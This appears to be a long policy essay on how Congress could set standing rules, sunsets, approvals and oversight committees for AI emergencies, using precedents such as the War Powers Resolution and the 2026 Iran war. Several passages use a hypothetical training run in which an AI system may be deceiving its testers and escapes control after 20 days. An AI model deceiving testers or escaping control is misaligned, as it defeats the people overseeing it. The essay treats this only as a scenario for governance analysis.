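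Withdrawing such a power is difficult. Congress authorized a war against Iraq in 2002, and the government used that authorization in January 2020 to justify killing an Iranian general, according to Task & Purpose. The House voted several times to repeal it, and the Senate did so in 2023, but repeal did not become law until December 2025, as part of the annual defense bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). The 2001 authorization is still in force.

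Lawyers disagree about how much the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) matters. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, argues that successive administrations stretched it "beyond any reasonable interpretation". Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, considers it "not terribly important today". The strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen partly support Goldsmith's view, since the White House justified them as self-defense. If presidents can fight without the AUMF, better wording in 2001 might have restrained them less than its critics hope.

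Wording would probably matter more in an AI law than in one authorizing military force. A president can claim constitutional authority to defend American troops under attack, but has a much weaker claim to control a private company's product without a statute, as the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure ruling showed. Wording would matter less for a government AI project, especially a military one, because the president would already be in charge of it.

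### Narrow triggers and blank checks

A legislature has to guess what the emergency will look like if it writes a narrow trigger for emergency action, or trust whoever applies the trigger if it writes a broad one. The table shows how three triggers would apply to the suspect training run. The first comes from the Kill Switch Act and the other two are hypothetical.

| Trigger | Would it cover the training run? | How far an official could stretch it |
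|---|---|---|
| A system has killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage | No, because nothing has happened yet | Not far, although damage estimates vary |
| Two independent teams of testers report signs of deception | Yes, if both teams report it | Quite far, if the official chooses the testers |
| The secretary finds that a system threatens national security | Yes | To almost any powerful system |

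The third trigger would have covered every AI emergency anyone has described so far. It would also let an administration shut down a company because its chief executive had criticized the president, if the secretary was willing to call that company's model a threat. A court might eventually rule against the shutdown, but the company could lose its customers before then.

The second option looks like the best compromise, but it depends on the concept of deception, which researchers may understand differently in two years. Testers in 2026 look for deception with particular methods. If those methods stop working, or if a later system causes harm without deceiving anyone, the trigger will fail when legislators are relying on it.

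An overly narrow trigger may also fail to restrain officials. If it leaves out a danger that they consider real, they will look for an older and broader statute, as they did in June. Congress's carefully written law might then go unused while officials rely on the vague one for everything.

A legislature could reduce the problem by setting narrower triggers for more severe actions. It could let an official order a three-day pause on modest evidence, because a mistaken pause would end after three days, but require much stronger evidence for a shutdown lasting months. The Kill Switch Act moves in this direction by requiring a proportionate response, and Lieu describes the policy as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". But under the act, the secretary only has to consider graduated measures when setting the technical requirements, and officials don't have to try a milder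 order before a severe one. The 2001 resolution, by contrast, let the president both interpret the trigger and use whatever force he thought necessary.

The risk of a court challenge gives Congress another reason to write specific laws. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect judges to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before deciding matters of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, because the law behind the plan didn't clearly allow it. Mark and Scher think a system for approving AI models would certainly raise the same issue. They also doubt that the Defense Production Act could authorize such a system, because Congress designed the act to increase the supply of critical goods, not restrict it.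 A vague AI law could therefore fail to restrain an official in the first week, and a court could still reject it a year later.

### Exempting AI rules from slow procedures

Congress could define the trigger for emergency action only in part and let an agency fill in the rest and keep it up to date. The agency would have to follow ordinary rulemaking procedures, which Mark and Scher consider too slow for AI. These procedures apply to general rules, such as a definition of dangerous capabilities, but not to an order against a single company.

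| Step in making a major rule | Time it can take |
|---|---|
| White House budget office reviews the proposal | Up to 90 days |
| Public comments on it | 30 to 60 days, or 180 for a complex rule |
| Agency answers the comments and drafts the final rule | No fixed limit |
| White House budget office reviews the final rule | Up to 90 days |

A rule with a 60-day comment period could take 240 days, not counting drafting. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the best models' time horizon would grow more than fourfold in that time. With a 180-day comment period, it would grow nearly tenfold.

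If the agency also wanted to send AI companies a standard set of questions, it would need separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this approval would take up to 208 days, though the steps they list total 268 days with the budget office's final review. They call the delay "unacceptable" and note that the agency might have to start again whenever it changed its questions to suit a new kind of model.

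Agencies can already skip public comment on rules for military and foreign affairs functions, or when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 Government Accountability Office review that found agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. Courts don't always accept a claim of good cause. They upheld a 2003 rule that let officials quickly take away the licenses of pilots they considered a security risk, but during the COVID-19 pandemic a court blocked the mask requirement on public transportation partly because the government had misused the exception. An agency that relied on good cause for an AI rule might not find out for months whether the rule was valid.

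Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to explicitly exempt AI approval rules from all three procedures. The Kill Switch Act does so at most by implication. It gives the secretary 90 days to issue the first rules, and a deadline that short can excuse an agency from the usual White House review. But the bill doesn't mention public comment, so a company could sue if the secretary skipped it.

These procedures are slow partly because they make officials listen to people outside the government. Companies, researchers and ordinary citizens can all comment, including those the White House would not consult. The agency has to respond to the comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. A complete exemption would save eight months or more, but it would remove one of the public's few chances to influence how officials use a power after Congress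 has granted it.

The three procedures don't deserve equal protection. White House review gives the president's staff more control over the agency but doesn't give the public any, so Congress could drop it with little loss of democratic control. The paperwork rules mainly protect people from having to fill in too many forms, which isn't a pressing concern when the rules apply to a handful of very large companies. Public comment is worth more, and an agency could keep most of its value by putting an urgent rule into effect at once, taking comments for 60 days, and then being required to revise or confirm the rule. Comments would come too late to prevent a mistake in the first two months, but the agency could still use them to correct it.

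### Consent before the facts

A deeper objection is that legislators can't meaningfully agree to a decision that nobody yet understands. The House members who voted for the 2001 resolution did not consider strikes in Nigeria, and most had left Congress by the time those strikes took place, so voters who disliked the strikes could hardly punish them. If Congress passed an AI emergency law in 2027 and an official used it in 2029 on a kind of system developed since, the official could cite the vote but not any debate about that use of the law.

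People make binding choices about situations they can't foresee. Someone who signs a medical directive doesn't know which illness will make it relevant, but doctors still respect it because it records what the patient values and the patient could have changed it at any time. By that comparison, advance consent is most convincing when legislators settle questions of value, such as how much of a lead over a rival they would give up for a lower risk of losing control of AI. It is least convincing when they hand over a power without settling anything, for example by letting an official decide alone when to use it.

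A patient can revoke an advance directive in a minute, but to revoke emergency powers, Congress would have to get past a veto from the president who holds them. An end date would help, because the president would then need Congress's agreement to keep the powers.

Legislators could also use drills to learn more about what they are agreeing to. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government write plans for specific AI emergencies, choose the triggers in advance and hold regular drills to find faults in the plans. Their recommendations are for executive agencies, but a congressional committee could run the same kind of drill on a draft bill. If a committee had spent an afternoon applying the Kill Switch Act to an unreleased model, it would probably have found the gap in the Act's definition of an incident.

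Even so, legislators would give more informed consent to an AI law than they gave to the laws officials use without one. Congress passed the export-control statute without debating when the government should switch off a chatbot. A legislator voting on the Kill Switch Act would at least know that the power concerned AI, who would hold it and what that person could order.

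## Can standing rules limit officials who move faster than oversight?

Congress doesn't have to foresee every use of an emergency power if the power expires automatically. Even when a legislature can't act in time, the outcome depends on whether the power continues or lapses by default. If it lapses, the officials who want to keep it have to find the votes, instead of its opponents having to find the votes to stop it. A deadlocked Congress would then end the power rather than preserve it.

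| Rule | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency | It continues as long as the president renews it each year | Two thirds of both chambers, if the president vetoes the attempt |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | It continues with no end date | The same |
| Unauthorized war, under the text of the 1973 law | It must end after 60 days | A new law authorizing the war |
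| Surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act of 2001 | Most expire at the end of 2005 | A new law renewing them |
| AI in sensitive government work, under a 2026 proposal | It stays illegal | A new law approving the system |

Automatic expiry can sometimes increase risk. Suppose an official halted the suspect training run under a law that ended every halt after 90 days. If Congress deadlocked, the training could restart, perhaps before anyone knew whether the system was deceiving its testers. Legislators could avoid this by setting separate defaults for the power and its effects. For example, the official's authority to order new halts might expire after 90 days, while an existing halt continued until independent testers cleared the system. The default should generally be whichever outcome is easier to undo, though legislators might disagree about which one that is if a rival is close behind.

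### The 60-day clock and the war with Iran

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorization has to tell Congress within 48 hours, and has to end their involvement within 60 days of that report unless Congress approves it. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely. These deadlines apply even if Congress never votes on the war.

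But Congress didn't define "hostilities" in the text. A House committee said the word covered a confrontation in which nobody had fired yet. Two years later, the State Department told Congress that "hostilities" meant units actively exchanging fire with an enemy. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* traces how presidents of both parties have used the narrower reading. In 2011 the Obama administration rejected the view of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and decided that its airstrikes in Libya weren't hostilities, partly because American forces were in little danger. In November 2025 a Trump administration official argued the same about strikes on boats accused of carrying drugs, since drones carried out most of the strikes and the crews couldn't hit back.

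On that reading, the clock might never start for a war that AI fights. A president could attack another country's networks for months without putting American soldiers at risk. Congress wrote the trigger when wars endangered troops, so it constrains presidents less as machines replace those troops.

Presidents have also reported long conflicts as a series of short ones. The Reagan administration reported its clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, sometimes adding that it considered the matter closed, so each report could start a new 60-day limit under the War Powers Resolution. The Biden administration did much the same with Iran-backed militias. Lawfare describes a subtler method, in which a president submits a report "consistent with" the resolution but doesn't cite the provision that starts the 60 days.

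The 2026 war with Iran tested all of this on a much larger scale. American forces began bombing on February 28 without authorization from Congress, and President Trump sent his report on March 2, so the 60 days ended on May 1. That day he wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7, CBS News reported. At a political event the same day, he said, "We're in a war". The Navy was still blockading Iran's ports, and on April 19 a destroyer had fired on an Iranian ship before marines seized it.

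In June, for the first time, both chambers passed a war powers resolution calling for a halt. The votes were 215–208 in the House and 50–48 in the Senate (Roll Call, 2026). It was a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president for signature, and a White House official said it had no force of law (Al-Monitor, 2026). Strikes resumed on July 7. *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the administration regarded the president's new letter as opening another 60-day window.

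Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trump acknowledged that the war had contributed to his party's defeat but said it would continue (Zengerle, 2026, *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*). The new majorities will still be too small to overcome a filibuster or a veto (Anderson, 2026, *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*). By December 5, 280 days had passed since the first strikes.

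The clock may have had some influence. The president wrote to Congress on the last day instead of ignoring the deadline, and he admitted that hostilities had begun, which presidents usually avoid doing. The law's procedures also forced members to vote on the war repeatedly. But the ceasefire began more than three weeks before the deadline, so the clock probably didn't cause it, and the fighting resumed when the president chose.

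The trigger was weak because it depended on the president's judgment of whether hostilities were still going on, as well as on a count of 60 days. An AI law that stopped a project from using a system after 60 days "unless the risk has ended" would have the same flaw. A safer version would stop the project on the sixtieth day unless Congress had passed an act naming that system, because an official can't easily dispute whether such an act exists.

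### Forty-eight national emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court made that method unusable in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the attorney general had let him stay in the country. The House canceled that decision under a law that let either chamber do so alone. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

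The case concerned immigration, but the same reasoning applied to similar clauses in many other laws, including the part of the War Powers Resolution that lets Congress order troops home by concurrent resolution. In 1985 Congress changed the emergencies law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Before the change, 218 representatives and 51 senators could have ended an emergency if every member voted. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so a president can now keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

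The act's sunset clause ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it, although Iran released the hostages in January 1981 (Little 2025, History.com). The country had around 40 active emergencies when Trump's second term began in January 2025. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the number at 48 by March 2026.

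The count somewhat overstates the danger, because many of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments and criminals, which few legislators want to end. But they also make it routine for presidents to keep emergency powers for decades. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that Trump has used these powers more than his predecessors, and recalls Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

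Congress could still write a better sunset clause under *Chadha*, because the Court objected only to Congress ending a power without the president. Congress could let a president declare an AI emergency for 30 days and require a new law to extend it. The president would then need majorities in both chambers to continue the emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act, he can continue one unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto.

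### Ackerman's rising majorities

A majority vote is a weak check if the president's party has the majority. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter test in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session and for at most two weeks if it wasn't. A majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Another two months would require the votes of 60% of legislators, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

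Ackerman drew on the Roman Republic, where the consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis but couldn't appoint themselves, and no dictator could serve more than six months. Rome named about ninety dictators in three centuries, and none stayed past the limit. Ackerman thought a modern country couldn't sensibly replace its leader mid-crisis, so he looked for a check that left the leader in place.

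He expected the rising majorities, which he called a "supermajoritarian escalator", to work partly through incentives. A president who would soon need opposition votes would use the powers more carefully. The ruling party would find it harder to campaign as the country's savior if the emergency depended on its opponents' consent. Legislators worried about civil liberties could vote for the emergency after an attack, when opposing it would be unpopular and futile, and vote against it a few months later with their reputations intact.

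The votes on Iran provide a rough test because Republicans controlled both chambers throughout. In the table, a vote against limiting the war counts as a vote to renew it.

| Vote in 2026 | To limit the war | Against limiting it | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, June | 215 | 208 | 49.2% |
| Senate, June 23 | 50 | 48 | 49.0% |
| House, July 23 | 214 | 208 | 49.3% |
| Senate, July 23 | 47 | 49 | 51.0% |
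| Senate, September 24 | 49 | 50 | 50.5% |

The July figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *House votes to limit Trump on Iran* (2026) and the September ones from CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. Under Ackerman's rules, the president would have needed a majority in early March, which he would probably have won. In early May, or June at the latest, he would have needed 60%. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so at least seven Democrats would have had to join them, and nothing in the later votes suggests they would have.

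This test is imperfect because members might have voted differently if a no vote had meant an immediate withdrawal, and because Ackerman was mainly concerned with detaining suspects after a terrorist attack, not with wars. Still, it shows that a loyal majority makes the first vote a formality, and that the power becomes hard to keep only when the required share of votes exceeds the ruling party's share of the seats.

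In a fast takeoff, the 60% test could come too late. A president whose party held 55% of both chambers could act alone for a week and then for two or three months with only that party's votes. If a large AI decision came up every three weeks, three to five would fall in that period. Congress could shorten the steps for AI so that the 60% test came after five weeks. Even the first vote, on day 7, would have some value if legislators knew what they were voting on, because the system in the earlier example didn't escape until day 20. Ackerman also wanted the legislature's minority to control access to information about the emergency, which would keep the president's party from hiding it.

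His argument assumes that the emergency doesn't threaten the government's survival, which may not be true of AI. He distinguished such threats from terrorist attacks, which kill people but leave the government standing. For attacks, he thought the greater danger was a government that became too strong in the long run. Losing control of an AI system might threaten the country's survival, which would make a rule that lets 21% of legislators end the emergency much less attractive. Whether a minority veto is wise again depends on what the emergency power does. It suits a power to detain people or deploy a new weapon, but it would be dangerous for a power to keep an unsafe model switched off.

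Ackerman's percentages would reliably bind Congress only if they were in the Constitution. A later Congress can change an ordinary statute by majority vote with the president's signature, so a united ruling party could repeal the 60% rule the week before it took effect. It would have to do so openly, and might lose some votes as a result.

### Permission for each deployment

O'Keefe's proposal of May 2026 would require the president to get Congress's permission before using AI in the government functions most open to abuse. Congress would list these functions, which O'Keefe calls Protected Use Cases, in a law. He suggests including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic use of the military. Using AI for any of these would be illegal by default, and Congress would lift the ban for one system at a time by ordinary legislation. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly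 bans the regular military from enforcing domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

O'Keefe imagines, for example, a system that searches purchased data, security camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications for possible crimes, gets warrants and recommends whom to prosecute. It would probably find thousands of real crimes. A president could also point it at political opponents and away from allies, and defendants would struggle to prove this because courts rarely accept claims of selective prosecution.

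To get approval, the administration would send Congress a description of the system, the models it runs on, its safeguards, its test results, who would operate it and for what. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress could add an end date, reporting duties or a clause that cancels the approval if officials break its terms. Two exceptions would apply from the start:

- narrow AI systems, which are unlikely to displace many civil servants
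- testing and development, because agencies can't propose a system they haven't been allowed to build

O'Keefe prefers this to general rules mainly because nobody can write down every choice that makes an AI system safe. Companies rely partly on giving their models good character, which a statute can't define. But senators already judge character case by case when they confirm cabinet secretaries, and an AI system that does most of a department's work could matter as much as its secretary.

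He finds it hard to imagine the executive branch automating itself without disaster unless Congress oversees it more aggressively. He acknowledges that Congress is unpopular and deadlocked, and that its deadlock could leave the government unable to use technology it needs. He would also give Congress its own technical office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, some shared staff, and secure facilities where members could try out prototypes.

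This reply makes a stronger case that oversight is needed than that Congress would provide it. A better reply is that under a default ban, the administration can't get what it wants if Congress deadlocks, so it has to bargain. It would have good reason to show a prototype to skeptical senators early, because 41 of them could block the bill with a filibuster. The drawback is that the same 41 could block a useful system for reasons unrelated to AI.

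New model versions are a harder problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. If each approval took a year, then at the pace METR measured, the newest models would have a time horizon about ten times as long as that of the model Congress had approved. O'Keefe would let Congress permit some changes in advance, such as security fixes and better interfaces, and forbid others, such as adapting the system for riskier work. Replacing the underlying model falls between these, because it could change the behavior that legislators had examined even though it might look like routine maintenance.

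Congress could approve a system together with the tests that any replacement model must pass, but someone would then have to decide whether a replacement had passed. Congress couldn't give its own technical office the legal power to reject one, because that would recreate the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*. An executive agency could decide, but its head would usually answer to the president. The best compromise might be to let the old model keep running, require a public test report on the new one, and have Congress vote on the year's replacements as part of the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. Using last year's model seems tolerable for prosecutions and domestic surveillance. It would be less tolerable for defending networks against a rival's newest system, so Congress would have good reason to exempt that use.

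The proposal also would not cover the suspect training run. Testing and development would be legal from the start, and AI research isn't among the functions O'Keefe suggests protecting. A government project could train its system, study it and use it to build a better one before needing anyone's permission.

### Rules that take effect by themselves

AI companies have used if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated level of ability. These are standing rules with a trigger, but the company can withdraw them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited this against it in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). If a statute imposed the same condition, the company would need Congress to release it.

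A statute can also include rules that apply automatically when an agency is slow or unwilling to act. Karen Kornbluh, who writes a newsletter on AI accountability, recommends default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste in 1984 (Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards by fixed dates. If the agency missed a date, companies could no longer put the untreated waste in landfills. Companies that would normally have welcomed a delay therefore had a reason to want the standards on time.

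Kornbluh wants such defaults because she expects less from agencies than Congress once did. The Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of vague laws. A president who opposes regulation can therefore keep an agency from acting, but under an automatic default, a strict rule takes effect if the agency does nothing.

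A deadline for officials works only if the default that applies when they miss it is strict. A plan from Senator Mark Kelly would give agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. If nothing happened when the six months ran out, a president could just wait. But if companies couldn't train larger models until the standards appeared, they would press for them immediately. A strict default also does more damage when officials miss the deadline for an innocent reason, and agencies might rush out weak standards to avoid triggering it.

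Two bills in Congress differ mainly in what happens if officials don't act. As Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until officials approved it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies more on officials choosing to step in. Neither bill would override stronger state laws. As of December 4, 2026, neither had become law, and a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft.

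The MONITOR Act has the better default for a dangerous product, but it applies at release. Like the Kill Switch Act, it could miss a model that a company uses only for its own research. Kornbluh describes a proposal from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would have testers check models before broad internal use as well, which is closer to when the danger starts.

Three states already have laws on frontier developers. The New York details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the audit requirement from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

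| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, and annual independent audits from 2028 |

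These laws help mostly by letting outsiders notice a problem sooner. In the example where a system escapes after 20 days, the deadlines in California's law and the Kill Switch Act could each leave only 5 days to respond, while New York's would leave 17. None of the three laws requires a company to stop training when something goes wrong. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that brings a developer under the law. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human researchers.

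States also have little power over federal officials. They can regulate a private company, but the Constitution generally prevents them from regulating the federal government's own work. If a president moved the leading project into a government laboratory, most of these laws' requirements would probably no longer apply. Only Congress could write a standing rule for that project.

### Who enforces a rule that officials ignore?

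A clear deadline achieves little if nobody can enforce it, as the war with Iran shows. On September 24, almost seven months after the first strikes, National Iranian American Council Action asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional. Hours later, the Senate rejected another resolution to stop it (Hurowitz 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*).

Such a case faces two obstacles before a judge considers the war itself. The person suing must have suffered a concrete injury, and courts often leave disputes about war to the elected branches. At a session described in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, legal experts agreed that individual legislators almost certainly can't sue, while a service member ordered into the war would have the strongest claim. Congress as an institution might also have a claim. Representative Gregory Meeks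 said in July that he would introduce a resolution to sue the administration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

A rule on government AI would face the same obstacles, and secrecy would add another. Anthropic could sue because officials had acted against it openly, but a person under surveillance by a secret AI system might never find out. Congress could help by stating in the law who may sue, and Kornbluh proposes letting citizens and state attorneys general enforce AI rules. Federal courts would still require citizens to show a real injury, so notifying the people affected matters as much as giving them the right to sue.

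Congress can use its spending power without waiting for a judge to agree to hear a case. The Constitution forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so if Congress does nothing, they can't spend. In 1973 Congress cut off the money for bombing Cambodia. In December 2026, Republicans needed some Democratic votes in the Senate to keep the government open after December 11. In return, Democrats asked for a ban on funding offensive operations against Iran, including the blockade, unless Congress authorized them. ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026) reports that at least one Republican senator called the idea sensible.

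That was the best opportunity opponents of the war had found, and it came more than nine months after the first strikes. The Defense Department had expected to spend about $37.5 billion on the war by the end of September, well before the negotiations. Any ban would also need Trump's signature, and Democrats conceded that his administration might evade it because he has repeatedly called the war defensive. Congress could make a funding rule for AI harder to evade by defining the forbidden spending by something auditors can count, such as computing power or payments to a named contractor.

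Subordinates can also enforce a rule by refusing to break it. O'Keefe would impose civil and criminal penalties on federal employees who willfully use a banned system, and on companies that willfully help them. He compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which makes it illegal for officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated. But the Justice Department would bring the prosecutions, and its leaders work for the president. The president could also pardon whoever broke the ban. Companies may be more dependable than employees, because a large company has to consider what a later administration might do to it.

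The same reasoning leads to law-following AI, meaning systems built to refuse illegal orders as a conscientious soldier or civil servant would. O'Keefe supports this but argues that it can't replace approval by Congress. The law has gaps that a capable system will be good at finding, and whatever it does within them is legal.

Ambiguous laws raise a further difficulty. If an official had told a law-following system on May 2, 2026, to plan the next stage of the blockade, the system would have had to decide whether the hostilities were over. The president had just told Congress that they were, but many legal scholars thought this was plainly wrong. If the system had accepted the administration's reading, it would have been no more of a check than a loyal aide. If it had relied on its own reading, an unelected machine would have been overruling the president on a question of war, and the company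 or agency that trained it would have influenced the answer.

Congress could write rules that leave little to interpret. An AI system could check whether a statute approving its use exists and hasn't expired much more reliably than it could decide what counts as hostilities. If it refused to run without current approval, officials wouldn't gain time by arguing over what the rules mean. They could still retrain the system or replace it with a more obedient one, so someone outside the executive branch would need to be able to inspect which model the government was running.

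## Can legislators and citizens deliberate faster?

A law can stop officials from acting until Congress votes, but the vote means little if legislators can't understand the decision in time. They have to learn the facts, find time to meet, hear from the people affected and negotiate an agreement. In the earlier timing test, legislators needed 40 days to debate the training run, but the system escaped after 20. The table uses an invented breakdown of those 40 days and shortens the two parts that Congress could most easily speed up.

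| Part of the debate | Days at the ordinary pace | Days after speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the facts | 14 | 2 |
| Finding time to meet | 10 | 1 |
| Hearing from people affected | 6 | 6 |
| Bargaining | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 19 |

Even if officials told Congress on the first day, the faster debate and enforcement of a remedy would take 29 days, including 10 for enforcement. Legislators would act before the escape only if they could enforce their decision within hours.

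### What slows a debate

Learning the facts takes so long partly because the record is so large. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* gives the example of an American air-pollution standard. Regulators took three years to change one number in it, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. The article argues that AI could let Congress, courts and the public query such records with much less effort. A committee aide could ask which test results conflict with an official's conclusion and have an answer in minutes.

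Congress had its own technology experts, in the Office of Technology Assessment, until 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames Newt Gingrich, then the House speaker, for the loss and wants Congress to rebuild the office.

Scheduling is the easiest part of the process to speed up, because a shorter wait for a meeting doesn't reduce the time for discussion. But the majority's leaders control the calendar. In September 2026, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. A law could require a committee to meet within a day of a warning, even if the majority's leaders preferred to wait.

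Bargaining is harder to speed up. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found legislators more willing to regulate AI but doubted they would do it quickly. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to curb large technology companies and slow AI development, while more pragmatic members of both parties want faster adoption and American leadership. These coalitions disagree about aims, so better information won't settle their dispute. AI could draft compromises overnight, but members still need time to find out what their opponents will accept. If leaders skip that step, the minority loses its chance to win concessions, such as the oversight that Democrats added to the 2020 relief law.

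Software can translate and sort thousands of public comments in an hour, but before people can comment, they need time to hear about a proposal and work out how it would affect them.

### The committee that oversaw the atom

Congress can spend much less time learning the facts if some of its members already know them. It tried this for three decades with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The government had kept the Manhattan Project secret from nearly all legislators. In 1946, Congress passed a law that placed atomic energy under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the joint committee. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from the same party in each group.

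The law also required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* explains that the commission might have ignored this duty if Congress had put it in a resolution instead of a law. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and ordered every other agency to give the committee any information it requested on atomic energy.

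Members had to fight to keep this right. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, withheld some information because he also advised the president confidentially. After years of conflict with the committee, he declined another term. The committee's senators confirmed his successor only after the new nominee assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

The committee had about 20 staff, twice what the law then allowed most committees, and it saw plans while they were still pending. From 1951, the commission couldn't share restricted data with another country until the committee had had the plan for 30 days. The committee rarely needed to use such powers, because officials usually negotiated with it first.

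One observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, the rescue of the *Nautilus* nuclear submarine from hostile naval officers, and almost all of the domestic atomic power program. The hydrogen bomb decision is the most similar of these to a decision about a secret training run. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed for one, and President Truman ordered work to go ahead in January 1950. Informed legislators therefore influenced an urgent and largely secret decision within five months, but they used their influence to speed up the weapon's development.

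The atomic energy committee had access to information that it guarded from other legislators. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after joining the atomic energy committee in 1971. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, found that its members and the executive tended to settle important questions in private negotiations instead of public or congressional debate. The House and Senate then received a single bill, which they seldom amended.

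By the 1970s, critics complained that the committee served the nuclear industry, and in 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The committee's members had long shared the goal of expanding nuclear power, which helped them work together but made them poor judges of reactor safety. The commission had the same conflict, since it both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress divided those jobs between two agencies in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977.

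An AI committee could develop the same problems as the atomic energy committee. Legislators with data centers in their districts would want seats on it, and secret briefings about China would give members a reason to favor speed. Term limits, which the atomic energy committee lacked, would help, as would reserved seats for members who doubt that the country should race. Congress could also assign safety and funding to separate committees, but they would then need time to settle their disagreements.

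Copying the 1946 wording wouldn't recreate the committee's power. In the 1970s Congress gave both intelligence committees the same right to be "fully and currently informed", and the 9/11 Commission still called their oversight dysfunctional. The atomic energy committee also benefited from presidents who were unwilling or unable to resist it, and *Chadha* has since ruled out many of its veto powers. The 9/11 Commission suggested the atomic energy committee as a model for intelligence oversight, but Congress didn't adopt it. A Senate Republican aide told Roll Call that "nobody wants to serve on a joint committee" and that even the atomic energy committee hadn't been very effective (*Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004).

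### The Gang of Eight

The eight congressional leaders who hear about the most sensitive covert actions also learn secrets early, but they can do much less with them.

| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Gang of Eight |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 18 | 8 |
| Expert help | About 20 staff | Little or none |
| When members learn of a plan | Often while officials are still forming it | Usually after the president approves it, before it begins |
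| Power over the plan | Could write bills and delay some actions | Can object, but can't veto |
| Main weakness | Shared the goals of the agency it oversaw | Members struggle to act on what they learn |

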